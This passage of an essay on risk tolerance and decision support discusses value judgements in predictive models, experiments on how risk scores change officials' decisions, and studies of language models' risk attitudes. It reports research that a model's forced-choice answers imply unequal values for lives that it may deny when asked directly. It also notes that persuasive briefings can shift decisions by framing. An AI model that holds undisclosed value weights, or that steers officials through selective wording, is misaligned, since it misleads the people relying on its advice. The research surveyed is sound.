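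A standard could raise or lower spending. If PG&E's remaining risk were above the limit, the company could use the standard to justify more work and higher bills. If the risk were below it, customers could argue that the company had done enough. Each side would therefore have a reason to dispute the estimate of remaining risk as well as the limit, so a standard would not end arguments about the models.

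As of October 2026, California has no risk tolerance standard. On 31 July, the four large utilities filed a joint survey of approaches to risk tolerance (SCE, PG&E, SoCalGas and SDG&E, 2026), and a judge then ordered them to supply more information. The CPUC has asked its staff for a proposal by 16 November 2026 and aims to issue a proposed decision in the last quarter of 2027.

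## Value judgements inside the models

The estimates that utilities and regulators argue over may themselves contain value judgements. PG&E's outage model gives recent years more weight than early ones, and the Ljubljana pipe model counted each failure 50 times. Some philosophers think that every estimate made for a public decision involves such judgements. If they are right, the emergency manager above the valley cannot treat the engineers' 2% estimate as a plain fact, however careful the engineers were.

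### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as part of their work, because they accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner thought the amount should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking a drug for a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand stronger evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Philosophers call his reasoning the argument from inductive risk.

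An engineer at the dam might test whether seepage has increased since last month. Suppose her test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detects 80% of real increases of a certain size. If she tightens the rule so that false alarms occur only 1% of the time, the same test detects about 56% of those increases. To choose between the rules, she has to compare the harm of a needless inspection with the harm of a missed leak, which she cannot do with hydraulics alone.

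In 2000 another philosopher, Heather Douglas, extended the argument to choices made long before the conclusion, such as how to interpret ambiguous data. Her main example was research on dioxins, in which pathologists had to decide whether borderline growths in rat livers counted as tumours. A pathologist who worries most about missing a carcinogen has a reason to count them as tumours.

To avoid this problem, Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let others decide what to do. The engineer would tell the manager there is an 85% chance that seepage has increased, and the manager would apply her own threshold.

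Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that an engineer who reports 85% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 85%, and that she could be wrong about that too. But uncertainty about a probability can be included in the probability itself, which weakens the objection. An engineer who thinks 1% and 3% are equally likely to be the right figure should report 2%, and can add that new readings would probably change it.

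Douglas's point is harder to answer. If one sensor gives strange readings, the engineer has to include, omit or adjust them before she can calculate any probability. She could calculate the result each way for that sensor, but not for every sensor, drawing and assumption in the file.

### A defence of value-neutral estimates

MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, argues that analysts should still aim for neutrality in what he calls core scientific inference, which covers weighing evidence, estimating quantities and choosing models. In this work, he argues, they should aim only to match reality. He accepts that people's values properly determine which risks to study, which options to consider and how to judge the results.

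He thinks Rudner's argument describes an outdated kind of regulation, in which scientists declared things safe or unsafe. One example is the Delaney Clause, a US ban on any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. The ban became unworkable as chemists found more and more carcinogens in ordinary food, some far more potent than others. Regulators now mostly ask how large a risk is and what it would cost to reduce it, so they need an estimate of the risk more than a ruling on whether something is safe.

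MacGillivray also argues that an analyst cannot know how bad an error would be without knowing what people will do with the estimate. If engineers overestimate a flood risk, a town may build a levee it does not need, or the government may move a whole village unnecessarily. The right amount of caution depends on the option, so an analyst who built it into the estimate would need a different estimate for each one. Other agencies may later reuse the figure for decisions the analyst did not foresee. Engineers also have no special authority to decide how much caution the public should pay for.

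His answer to Douglas is to run several plausible models, vary the uncertain inputs, and use the whole range of results in a decision analysis with explicit value judgements. This can work well in the dam example. Suppose nine seepage models give about 2% and a tenth, supported by weaker evidence, gives 8%. If the engineers give the tenth model a 5% chance of being right, the combined estimate is 2.3%. If they give it 20%, the estimate is 3.2%. The manager, whose threshold is 1.1%, should evacuate in either case. Her colleague, whose threshold is 3.3%, should evacuate only if the tenth model has more than about a 22% chance of being right. The engineers do not have to settle how much evidence is enough, because they can show that most answers lead to the same decision.

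This remedy cannot cover a model that nobody runs. MacGillivray accepts that analysts can rarely quantify every source of uncertainty, and says that their effort should match the scale of the problem. Judging that scale means judging how bad a failure would be, so even on his account values influence the estimate. But they influence how much analysis the engineers do, which is much less worrying than influencing what they report. An engineer who runs extra models because 12,000 people live below the dam is being thorough, but if she reports only the 8% for that reason, she has made part of the manager's decision without telling the manager.

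Engineers can aim for neutrality in the calculation itself, provided they show the alternatives they considered, but not everything that goes into the 2% is neutral.

### Bringing in the people affected

In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council published *Understanding Risk*, which took a different approach from the council's 1983 report. Its chapter on judgement says that experts make disputable choices at every step of a risk study, starting with how they define the problem. The committee wanted analysts to discuss those choices with affected people during the analysis, instead of consulting them only about the results.

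Some of its examples concern options that analysts left out. In the 1970s, US studies compared the risks of coal and nuclear power without considering slower growth in electricity demand. Even accurate figures could not help anyone who thought the country needed fewer power stations of either kind.

In another example, California sprayed the pesticide malathion in the early 1990s to eradicate the Mediterranean fruit fly, and analysts focused on the danger to residents' health. They assumed that the flies had recently arrived on infested fruit, but critics argued that the flies were already breeding in the state, in which case spraying could not eradicate them and biological control deserved study. The critics also thought that the state had a motive for its assumption, because spraying was a cheap way to convince importers that Californian produce was free of flies.

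MacGillivray and the committee disagree less than it might seem. He accepts that the public should help to frame the problem, and notes that citizens' panels rarely deal with technical inference. The fruit fly case suggests that discussion can improve the technical part too. A challenge from outside can reveal that the analysts have assumed an answer to whether flies are breeding in California, even though a vote cannot settle that question. Residents below the dam might know that heavy rain floods the only road out, which would change the estimate of deaths regardless of anyone's values.

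Deliberation is slow, and well-organised groups can dominate it. The manager has no time for it tonight, so the county would have to hold these discussions when it commissions the model, while the engineers can still change what the model predicts.

### Choices in a predictive model

A modelling choice involves a value judgement if two people who agree about all the evidence could still choose differently because they care about different things. Analysts can remove some of these judgements from a model, but they can only disclose the rest and vary them to show how much difference they make.

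Every model needs a definition of failure. Suppose that 50 of a utility's 1,000 pipes leak in a year, and 10 of those leaks are large enough to close a street. The risk of failure is 5% if any leak counts and 1% if only street-closing leaks do. A shopkeeper with a damp cellar would prefer the first definition, and a bus company would prefer the second. Analysts have to choose what to count, but the utility can train a model for each definition and publish both figures.

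The records also determine which harms a model can predict. In 1987 two men looking for scrap metal in Brazil opened a capsule of radioactive caesium. The National Academies' chapter reports that four people died and 50 needed treatment. The clean-up cost $20 million, and the wholesale value of the state's farm produce fell by half. In a database of deaths and injuries, this would look like a small local accident. Since no database covers everything people care about, the analyst should list the missing harms and ask the people affected whether the list is complete.

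#### How a 5% risk becomes 34%

The training loss is the penalty that a model learns to minimise. Developers sometimes make it larger for a missed failure than for a false alarm. Suppose a utility counts each burst pipe 10 times during training. If 5 of 100 similar pipes burst, the model learns as if 50 had burst and 95 had not. Its risk estimate is therefore 50/145, or 34%, when the true figure is 5%.

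In general, if p is the true risk and each failure counts w times, the average penalty for reporting q is

−wp ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and the report that minimises it is

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

The weighting does no harm if the utility treats q as a score and replaces every pipe that scores above 50%. A score of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 1 in 11, which is the right threshold for a utility that considers a missed burst 10 times as bad as a needless replacement. The weighting does cause harm when someone reads a score of 34% as a probability. A manager who applies her threshold of 1 in 11 to these scores will replace pipes with a true risk as low as 1%. She has applied the same value judgement twice, so the utility acts as if a missed burst were 100 times as bad as a needless replacement.

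Analysts can remove this judgement. They can train the model with equal weights, or convert its scores back with

p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

Choosing a loss function still involves a smaller value judgement, because a simple model cannot fit every pipe well and even symmetric losses, such as log loss and the Brier score, differ in which errors they penalise most. The analysts can only name the loss they used and check whether another one would change the decisions.

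#### Gaps, recent years, caution and labels

Missing records force a similar choice. Suppose 40 of a utility's 1,000 pumps failed last year, 900 did not, and nobody recorded what happened to the other 60. Leaving those 60 out gives a failure rate of 4.3%. If they all kept working, the rate was 4%, and if they all failed, it was 10%. An engineer who fears failures more than wasted repairs will be tempted to assume that all 60 failed. She should instead report the range of 4% to 10%, which only better records can narrow.

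How much extra weight to give recent years is mostly a question of fact rather than a value judgement. Suppose pipes failed at a rate of 2% a year for ten years and then 5% a year for five. Equal weights give an average of 3%, doubling the weight of the recent years gives 3.5%, and using only those years gives 5%. The analyst can choose a weighting without relying on her values by withholding the latest year's data from the model and checking which weighting predicts it best. Dams fail too rarely for this test to be very informative, so a dam engineer can only show the results under several weightings.

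Engineers often fill a gap in their knowledge with a deliberately cautious value. These values compound. If an engineer uses cautious values for three inputs and each doubles the estimated risk, an estimate of 2% becomes 16%. If each input has only a 5% chance of being as bad as she assumed, and the inputs are independent, the chance that all three are that bad is 1 in 8,000. The manager sees 16% and cannot tell how much of it is caution. Where the engineer knows the plausible range of each input, she can use the whole range and let the manager decide how much caution to build into the threshold.

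Where she does not, somebody has to set a default. MacGillivray notes that laws and official guidance already fix many such choices. He thinks institutions are better placed to make them than individual analysts because institutions have the time and authority to compare the consequences of each kind of error. A default rule is still a value judgement, but the public can at least find out who made it. MacGillivray also warns that conventions can cause trouble when nobody states their assumptions or checks them against evidence.

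Rounding a probability to "high", "medium" or "low" is the easiest of these judgements to remove, because the software can print the number instead. If the manager also wants a coloured warning, the colour should change at a threshold she sets.

### Risk attitudes in language models

When a language model replies that the risk is "low" and an evacuation "premature", it combines a rounded estimate with a recommendation. An engineer who knows that a pipe model counted each failure 10 times can reverse the effect with a formula. No such formula exists for a language model, because its tendencies come from vast amounts of text and several stages of training. Researchers have to infer its attitude to risk from its answers.

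Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, asked 30 language models 100 times each how much of an imaginary $10 they would stake on a bet with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The models' average stakes ranged from $0.71 to the full $10. Models that described themselves as risk-loving also tended to stake more.

The researchers then trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on about 180 further pairs of good and bad answers to make it more harmless, helpful and honest. Afterwards, it described itself as risk-averse 98% of the time. Telling it to be risk-loving did not easily reverse the change.

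The same training, though intended to change the model's values, also changed its forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues had the model read companies' earnings calls and score how much each company would invest in future. The original model's average score was 0.124. A version trained only to be harmless averaged 0.050, and the version trained on all three qualities averaged 0.001. Training on a single quality made the scores better predictors of actual investment, but the scores from the version trained on all three no longer predicted it on their own. The experiment used one small model from 2023 and one financial task, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

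Later models behave differently. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices between pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the results were described as gains or losses, and whether they asked for no explanation, a short one or a mathematical one. They also either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past results.

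The models fell into two groups. Leading reasoning models, which developers train to work through mathematical problems, usually chose the gamble with the higher average payoff. Their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary agent that always does. For leading conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5, and swapping the order of the options often changed their answers.

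Ge and colleagues also fitted a measure of risk attitude to the choices, on which 1 is neutral and lower values are more cautious. GPT-4.1, a conversational model, looked cautious when the prompt stated the odds (0.51) and slightly risk-seeking when it listed past results (1.12). These values are rough because the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles and the formula fitted GPT-4.1's choices poorly. Ge and colleagues warn against treating them as precise.

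Reasoning models are clearly the more consistent of the two, but that does not make them neutral advisers. Judging options only by their average payoff is also a risk attitude. In the earlier power line example, an adviser who did this would leave the line on, while a utility with a risk tolerance of $1 billion should shut it off.

### Exchange rates between lives

Language models' choices can also imply value weights. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring an answer of "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome, so that a larger gap in utility meant a more reliable preference. The largest models' preferences were circular (X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X) in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes.

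To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people in each one:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If the curve is ln N for one country and ln N − 2.3 for another, saving ten people in the second country has the same utility as saving one in the first, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o's answers, analysed this way, implied that roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. A direct question about this preference may still get a denial from the same model.

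An official who relied on such a model to rank flood defences would want to know whether the ten-to-one rate is real. There are reasons to doubt it. The model only had to say which state of the world it would prefer, and answering "A" or "B" did not commit it to any action. It also had no way to say that it was indifferent. When 24 models had that option in *Mind the Gap* (2026), they answered "equal preference" or "depends" in 48.2% to 100% of the questions about their stated preferences. Many of the firm preferences in forced-choice tests may therefore come from the format of the test.

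The logarithmic curve is also a strange way to value public safety, because saving 30 people instead of 3 adds as much utility as saving 300 instead of 30. Few emergency managers would accept that 27 extra lives are worth as much as 270.

The implied exchange rates also depend on the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 1.2 million choices made by five models. Some questions stood alone, while others were part of a task such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. A rate of ten to one in one setting could therefore be about four to one or 25 to one in another.

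Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities they measured stayed consistent under translation, rewording and added irrelevant text. The two results are compatible, since Trhlik and colleagues changed the model's task and not just the wording. They also found that a question with no context is not a neutral baseline. In a related test on countries, all five models favoured richer countries more when given the bare question than on average across the settings.

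None of the tests involved a flood or a blackout, so they don't show what rate a model would apply in an emergency briefing. They do show that a model's weights can be both unequal and unstable, though not that GPT-4o assigns a fixed value to an American life. Either problem is a good reason not to let a model supply the weights. A county council could debate and reject a constant weight of ten to one, but it has no set figure to debate if the weight changes when someone asks for a press release instead of a memo.

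The same difficulty affects systems in which officials describe their priorities in ordinary words and a language model converts them into numerical weights for an optimiser. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable set of dollar values could reproduce the numbers that models give, and concludes that it could not. Even if a model passed this test, the result would apply only to the items and prompts tested. Officials should see and approve the weights before the optimiser runs.

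### Checking a language model's probabilities

A model can have a steady risk attitude and still estimate probabilities wrongly. In the gambling experiments, the prompt gave the odds or a list of results from which the model could work them out, but no prompt contains the odds that a dam will fail.

A language model's forecasts need the same calibration test as a pipe model's. If engineers test the language model on pump failures, for example, they must count only failures that occurred after its training ended, because its training data may include reports of earlier ones.

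Language models, unlike pipe models, also need to be tested for whether their estimates change with the setting. An engineer should ask for the same probability in a technical note, a briefing for the mayor and a message to residents. The three estimates should be identical because the facts are the same. Trhlik and colleagues' results concern preferences, but they give a reason to test estimates too. Good results on elections or share prices would not show that a model's estimates for pumps are consistent.

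If a calibrated model of the equipment exists, it is safer for the language model to quote that model's figure. The engineer then only has to check that the language model copied the number correctly and kept the conditions attached to it.

### Adjusting the risk attitude or withholding advice

Paté-Cornell wants designers to disclose the risk attitude built into a system and, where necessary, let the user adjust it at the time of the decision. She gives the example of Emirates Team New Zealand, which won the America's Cup sailing race in 2024 with an AI system that advised the skipper. The owner, the skipper and to some degree the crew had helped design the system from the beginning, so its advice reflected the risks they wanted to take. She adds that a skipper's attitude may change during a race if a rival does unexpectedly well.

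The power line example shows how this would work for infrastructure. The risk tolerance R is a visible number in the formula, and the recommendation changes when R crosses about $1.2 billion. An officer who disagrees with the recommendation can see whether they dispute R or the probability of a fire.

Letting the user set the level of risk could lead to disputes about liability. Paté-Cornell gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes after its passenger has chosen a high-risk setting. A utility's officer would also be setting the level of risk for other people. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask what limits designers should place on the attitudes to risk a system may adopt, since a system that matches a reckless user will be reckless too. For infrastructure, the body accountable to the public should decide the range of allowed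 settings, and the officer should choose only within that range.

Language models are harder to adjust because they have no single number to change, but some training methods do shift their preferences. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama and OLMo took more risks than people typically do, and describes a training method that brought their choices closer to those of people with given profiles. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members were based on census profiles, and the model's political bias fell. However, simulating an assembly does not involve consulting real people. Ouyang and colleagues found that instructions could not reliably undo the caution that training had produced in Mistral, so an official cannot assume that a sentence in the prompt will set a model's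 risk attitude.

The alternative is for the system to report the probability of failure and the consequence profile of each option without recommending one. The official could not then adopt someone else's risk attitude by accident, and nobody would have to find that attitude inside the model. Earlier judgements would remain, such as how failure is defined and which harms are recorded. The official would also have to combine the figures herself, which is feasible for one dam with three options. Staff at a utility with thousands of power lines could not do this by hand in an hour, and those who tried would probably weigh similar lines differently.

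The better choice depends on the kind of system. An optimiser with visible weights can make recommendations, as long as it also shows which weights would change them. The official can then use the arithmetic without accepting the system's values. A language model should not add a recommendation of its own, because nobody can yet state how it weighs outcomes or keep that weighting consistent. It can still explain the estimates and report the result of a separate calculation. For the dam, its text would give the 2%, the interval around it and the expected effects of each option, and leave out words such as "low" and "premature".

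## How model advice changes people's decisions

An engineer or a language model can give the emergency manager the 2% estimate without a recommendation, so that the value judgements remain hers. This works only if the figure improves her belief about the dam (P in the expected utility calculation) and leaves her weighing of deaths, costs and false alarms (U) unchanged. If seeing the figure made her more cautious and lowered her action threshold from 1.1% to 0.5%, the model would have changed the county's evacuation policy without any official choosing to change it.

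### An experiment on loans and bail

A risk score may lead an official to refuse a loan by raising their estimate of the risk, or by making them less willing to accept the same risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment designed to distinguish these two effects.

The 2,140 participants were members of the US public, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. About half considered whether to hold criminal defendants in jail until trial, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans. Both decisions involve more than risk. A released defendant may skip the trial or be arrested again, but jail takes away the liberty of someone no court has convicted. A borrower may default, but the loans exist to help people on low incomes who cannot borrow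 affordably from banks.

In each setting, a random half of the participants saw a computer's risk estimate for each case, with no recommendation. Within each half, about a quarter of the participants predicted the risk for 40 people, and the others made decisions about 30 people from the same pool. Participants who made predictions could earn a bonus based on the Brier score.

The predictions stood in for what the decision-makers believed. If predictors who saw the tool gave an applicant a 30% risk on average, Green and Chen assumed that decision-makers who saw the tool believed the same. They did not ask the decision-makers directly, because the question itself would have made them think more about risk. They then fitted the formula

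ln(odds of refusal) = a + b × risk + c × tool + d × risk × tool

Here "refusal" means rejecting a loan or detaining a defendant, "risk" is perceived risk, and "tool" is 1 for participants who saw the computer's estimate and 0 for the others. If the tool changes only people's beliefs about risk, c and d are zero, because people respond to a given perceived risk in the same way with or without the tool.

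In the loan setting, c was clearly above zero. The tool made people's predictions more accurate and much more optimistic, and the average perceived risk of default fell from 38.5% to 24.3%. According to the researchers' simulation, this change in beliefs alone would have cut rejections from 22% to 15%, but they rose to 23%. The gap between 15% and 23% is the 8.3% reduction in government aid that the study reports, or about eight fewer loans for every 100 applicants.

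The fitted formula also gives an action threshold, the perceived risk at which a typical participant becomes more likely to reject an applicant than to approve them. This threshold fell from about 69% without the tool to 52% with it. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7% to 18.8%.

In the bail setting, the threshold fell only slightly, from about 46% to 45%, but participants responded more sharply to differences in risk. The tool reduced the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points for one with a perceived risk of 60%. In the simulation, this change in how participants weighed risk reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, so the gap between the two groups grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

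Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen the tool gave more weight to risk in their decisions, but afterwards expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

Another possible explanation for the loan result is that participants who only had to decide were less attentive to the tool than those whom the researchers paid to predict. If the decision-makers still believed that applicants were about as risky as before, they would have rejected about as many, which is roughly what happened. Green and Chen rule out some alternatives, such as greater confidence in the estimates, but they did not measure the decision-makers' own beliefs. Inattention explains the bail result less well, because ignoring the tool would normally weaken the link between estimated risk and detention, but that link became stronger.

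The experiment shows that a risk estimate alone can change how lay people weigh risk, but it doesn't show how much one would change an engineer's decisions. The participants spent about 19 minutes on the whole task, had no professional training in it, and made decisions that affected nobody's life. None of the decisions involved infrastructure. The tool also rounded its estimates to the nearest 10%, so it would have shown the dam's 2% risk as zero.

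### When a recommendation becomes the default

A recommendation can put more pressure on an official than a probability does. If her decision turns out to be wrong, she can point to the advice if she followed it, but has to explain herself if she rejected it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this pressure mathematically by adding a personal penalty for mistakes that go against the advice.

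The emergency manager's threshold was a/(a + b), where a is the harm of a needless evacuation (1 point) and b is the benefit of evacuating before a breach (90 points). Suppose the software recommends evacuation, and she expects extra blame D if she overrules it and the dam fails. Her threshold becomes

a / (a + b + D)

If D is also 90, the threshold falls from 1.1% to 1/181, or about 0.55%. Suppose an engineer she trusts has just inspected the seepage and, after considering everything, including the software's advice, she estimates the risk at 0.8%. By her own values she should wait, but fear of blame leads her to evacuate.

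A recommendation to stay has the opposite effect. If she expects 2 extra points of blame for a needless evacuation against advice, her threshold rises to 3/93, or 3.2%. If she estimates the risk at 2%, she would then follow whichever recommendation the software gave, without any change in her estimate or in how much she cares about the residents.

Decision makers are often blamed more for one kind of error than for the other. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to be sued, and that nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Similarly, after a power shutoff, nobody learns whether the line would have started a fire. But if a PG&E officer left the power on when the company's tool scored the fire five times worse than the outage, and people died, the decision would be very hard to justify. Blame for a needless evacuation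 is easier to assign, because everyone in the valley can see that the dam held.

An official who follows advice too closely fails to use information the software lacks, such as the engineer's report. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some situations every possible recommendation leads to worse decisions than no advice. The danger is greatest when the official is likely to be wrong whatever she does, because her wish to avoid blame can then determine her choice.

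One proposal is that if people follow a particular recommendation too readily, the software should give it less often, and that it should answer "don't know" in borderline cases. If that answer carries no blame, a well-designed system can produce decisions at least as good, on average, as those either the official or the algorithm would make alone. If people treat a high score as an instruction, the software could also withhold scores in the middle of the range.

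Withholding borderline scores is a poor fit for the dam, because the designer must know an official's threshold to know which scores are borderline. Software built for the manager (threshold 1.1%) would hide a different range of scores than software built for her colleague (3.3%), which would put the value judgement back inside the system. The county would also find it hard to justify software that had hidden a 2% estimate for a dam that later failed. The model has a more useful implication here, which is that an explicit recommendation gives no new information to officials who already see the full probability and can only distort their decisions.

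The theory has some support from real courts. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Albright that isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that the recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

### Child welfare workers who kept their first decision

Officials may also ignore a score almost completely. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided which of 207 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

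Teams with access discussed each report before they looked up the score. If the score matched their view, they moved on. They found scores in the middle of the range "useless". When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, often by arguing that the software gave too much weight to a family's past. This objection had some merit, since the score did not use anything in the new report. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, and both times the team decided to look into the family further.

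They also found no significant statistical link between scores and decisions, but the sample was too small to rule one out. At a score of 20, the odds of an investigation could be anywhere from about a sixth of the odds at a score of 1 to three times as high (95% interval). The data come from one county, soon after it introduced the software, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them. In a larger randomised trial in the same county, workers who saw scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. The scores could have made their beliefs about risk more accurate, made them more cautious, or both.

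In one meeting, workers worried that a supervisor might overturn their decision "because of the score". McLaughlin and Spiess describe this kind of pressure, but it was rare in Douglas County.

The order of the steps may partly explain the contrast with Green and Chen's participants, who saw the computer's estimate before they decided. In earlier experiments, the same researchers found that people's predictions were modestly more accurate and fairer when they made their own before seeing the tool's. Explanations and feedback did not improve performance. Deciding first protects an official's own judgement, but it probably also makes a good warning easier to dismiss.

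### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow wrong advice, and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. Counting how often people accept advice cannot distinguish these errors from good judgement. Suppose a model assesses 100 pumps and gets 90 right, and an engineer overrules it on 20. If she corrects 8 of its mistakes but overturns 12 of its correct answers, she gets 86 right, four fewer than if she had followed the model every time.

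Green and Chen report that people often discount accurate algorithmic advice and have trouble judging when to depart from it. They also report that incorrect predictions can make experts' judgements worse. Judges in several places have overruled release recommendations more often than reformers expected, so detention stayed higher than planned.

Much of this research provides little evidence about professionals using a tool they know well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, finds that studies often use lay users and online workers as participants, and that about a third used simulated AI instead of a working system. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that most proposed safeguards focus on the operator, although the people subject to a decision also need to be able to understand and question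 it. In the valley, those people are the 12,000 residents.

### Evidence from control rooms

There is little evidence about how risk advice changes infrastructure operators' decisions. The most relevant project is AI4REALNET, a European programme that develops AI assistants for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, covers the project's work up to September 2025. It describes 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios and methods for measuring operators' workload and trust, but gives no results from operators. In February 2026 the project's coordinator said the software was still being tested (Bessa, 2026, *AINETUS*, a presentation to an energy software group). The project runs until March 2027.

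*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a scenario in which a power grid dispatcher watches for overloaded lines and an AI assistant recommends an action, giving its predicted effect and the model's confidence. The dispatcher can accept the recommendation, ask for an explanation or look for another action. Nothing in this arrangement shows the dispatcher how the software weighed, for example, the cost of changing a power station's output against the risk of an overload.

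Other control-room research covers different questions. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) includes a simulation with human participants, but on partly automated train driving, not advice about risk. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) tested four levels of support, one of them with AI, in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Its 92 participants had training in chemical engineering and were 25 years old on average, so few could have been veteran operators.

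Air traffic control offers better evidence about professionals. In one set of simulations, 34 controllers received AI advice on how to keep aircraft apart. They responded more favourably when the advised distance was close to the margin they preferred. A controller who rejects such advice may therefore accept the software's prediction of where the aircraft will go but want a different safety margin. A utility that measured only how often its staff accepted advice could not tell whether they disagreed with the prediction or the margin.

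Controllers can also work safely with imperfect tools. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British controllers, found that they learn, through daily use and from colleagues, where each tool is dependable and where it needs a workaround. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) recommends protecting this expertise as AI arrives. An emergency manager has much less chance to develop such expertise because she may see only one serious dam alert in her career.

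### Comparing forms of advice

The county could present its estimate in at least four ways.

| Form of advice | What the manager would see | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability only | A 2% chance of failure before Thursday | Changed how Green and Chen's lay participants weighed risk |
| Probability with consequences | The 2%, with the deaths and costs expected under each option | None of the studies above tested it |
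| Ranked options | 1. Evacuate, 2. Post a crew, 3. Stay | Little direct evidence, though related designs look promising |
| Single recommendation | "Evacuate" | Theory predicts that officials will follow it too often, and the bail study found a change in how judges weighed risks |

None of these studies compares all four forms with the same people, so we cannot rank them from this evidence, but it does give reasons to avoid some designs. The screen in Douglas County showed the probability of removal at each score, under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20, but the workers discussed only the score. A number without a unit, such as PG&E's 7 for catastrophic fires, can cause the same confusion because nobody can compare it with an action threshold.

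Showing consequences beside the probability may reduce the kind of excess caution seen in the loan experiment. The tool in that experiment displayed the chance of default but not what a family loses when the government refuses a loan. For the dam, a display could show the $15 million cost of evacuating and the likely death of a patient as prominently as the 2% probability. This hypothesis is reasonable, but a county should test it before relying on it.

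A list of options helps an official see alternatives she might have missed, such as posting a crew. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It gives evidence for and against a range of options, to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) distinguishes two ways software can help pilots choose where to divert. The software can name an airport and leave the pilot to check the choice, or it can help the pilot at each step, from finding nearby airports to comparing their risks and benefits.

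An AI system can list options and their consequences without value weights, but it needs weights to rank the options and may need them to shorten the list. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) reports that people made better decisions in a game when an AI system reduced the number of actions they could choose from. A game has an agreed score, which the system can use to identify poor moves. In decisions about a dam or a power line, software that lacks information about the official's priorities can safely hide an option only if another option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

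### Persuasive text

A language model can also argue for an option, and may be very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The result suggests that skilfully written text can affect trade-offs as well as beliefs, because a donor gives up money for something else she values. Donating to a cause is very different from ordering an evacuation, and persuasion can be useful when it gets people to take good evidence seriously. But a briefing could change the manager's decision without changing the 2% figure, by describing the nursing-home patients at length and the families in the upper valley in a single line.

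A county could test whether the wording of a briefing changes decisions by giving two groups of trained managers the same figures with differently written briefings. If one group evacuates much more often, the difference comes from the text. The county should then ask whether the more persuasive briefing added a relevant fact or only made one consequence more vivid.

### Can advice make decisions steadier?

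People who worry that advice will disturb officials' values assume that those values are settled. Defenders of decision support can reply that unaided officials are often inconsistent. Green and Chen themselves cite research showing that judges are prone to many of the same biases as lay people, including being swayed by how a choice is framed. If a manager would evacuate on Monday but wait on Tuesday with the same evidence, a tool that led her to apply one threshold on both days would make her decisions fairer and easier to predict.

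The bail results partly support this. Without the tool, the chance of detention rose from 25% to 75% as perceived risk went from about 27% to 64%. With the tool, the same rise took place between 32% and 57%. The midpoint of the range hardly changed, so participants seem to have applied much the same standard more consistently. In the simulation, this shift also reduced detention in both racial groups and raised the share of "accurate" decisions (detaining those who would have missed trial or been arrested again and releasing the others) from 57.7% to 60.4%.

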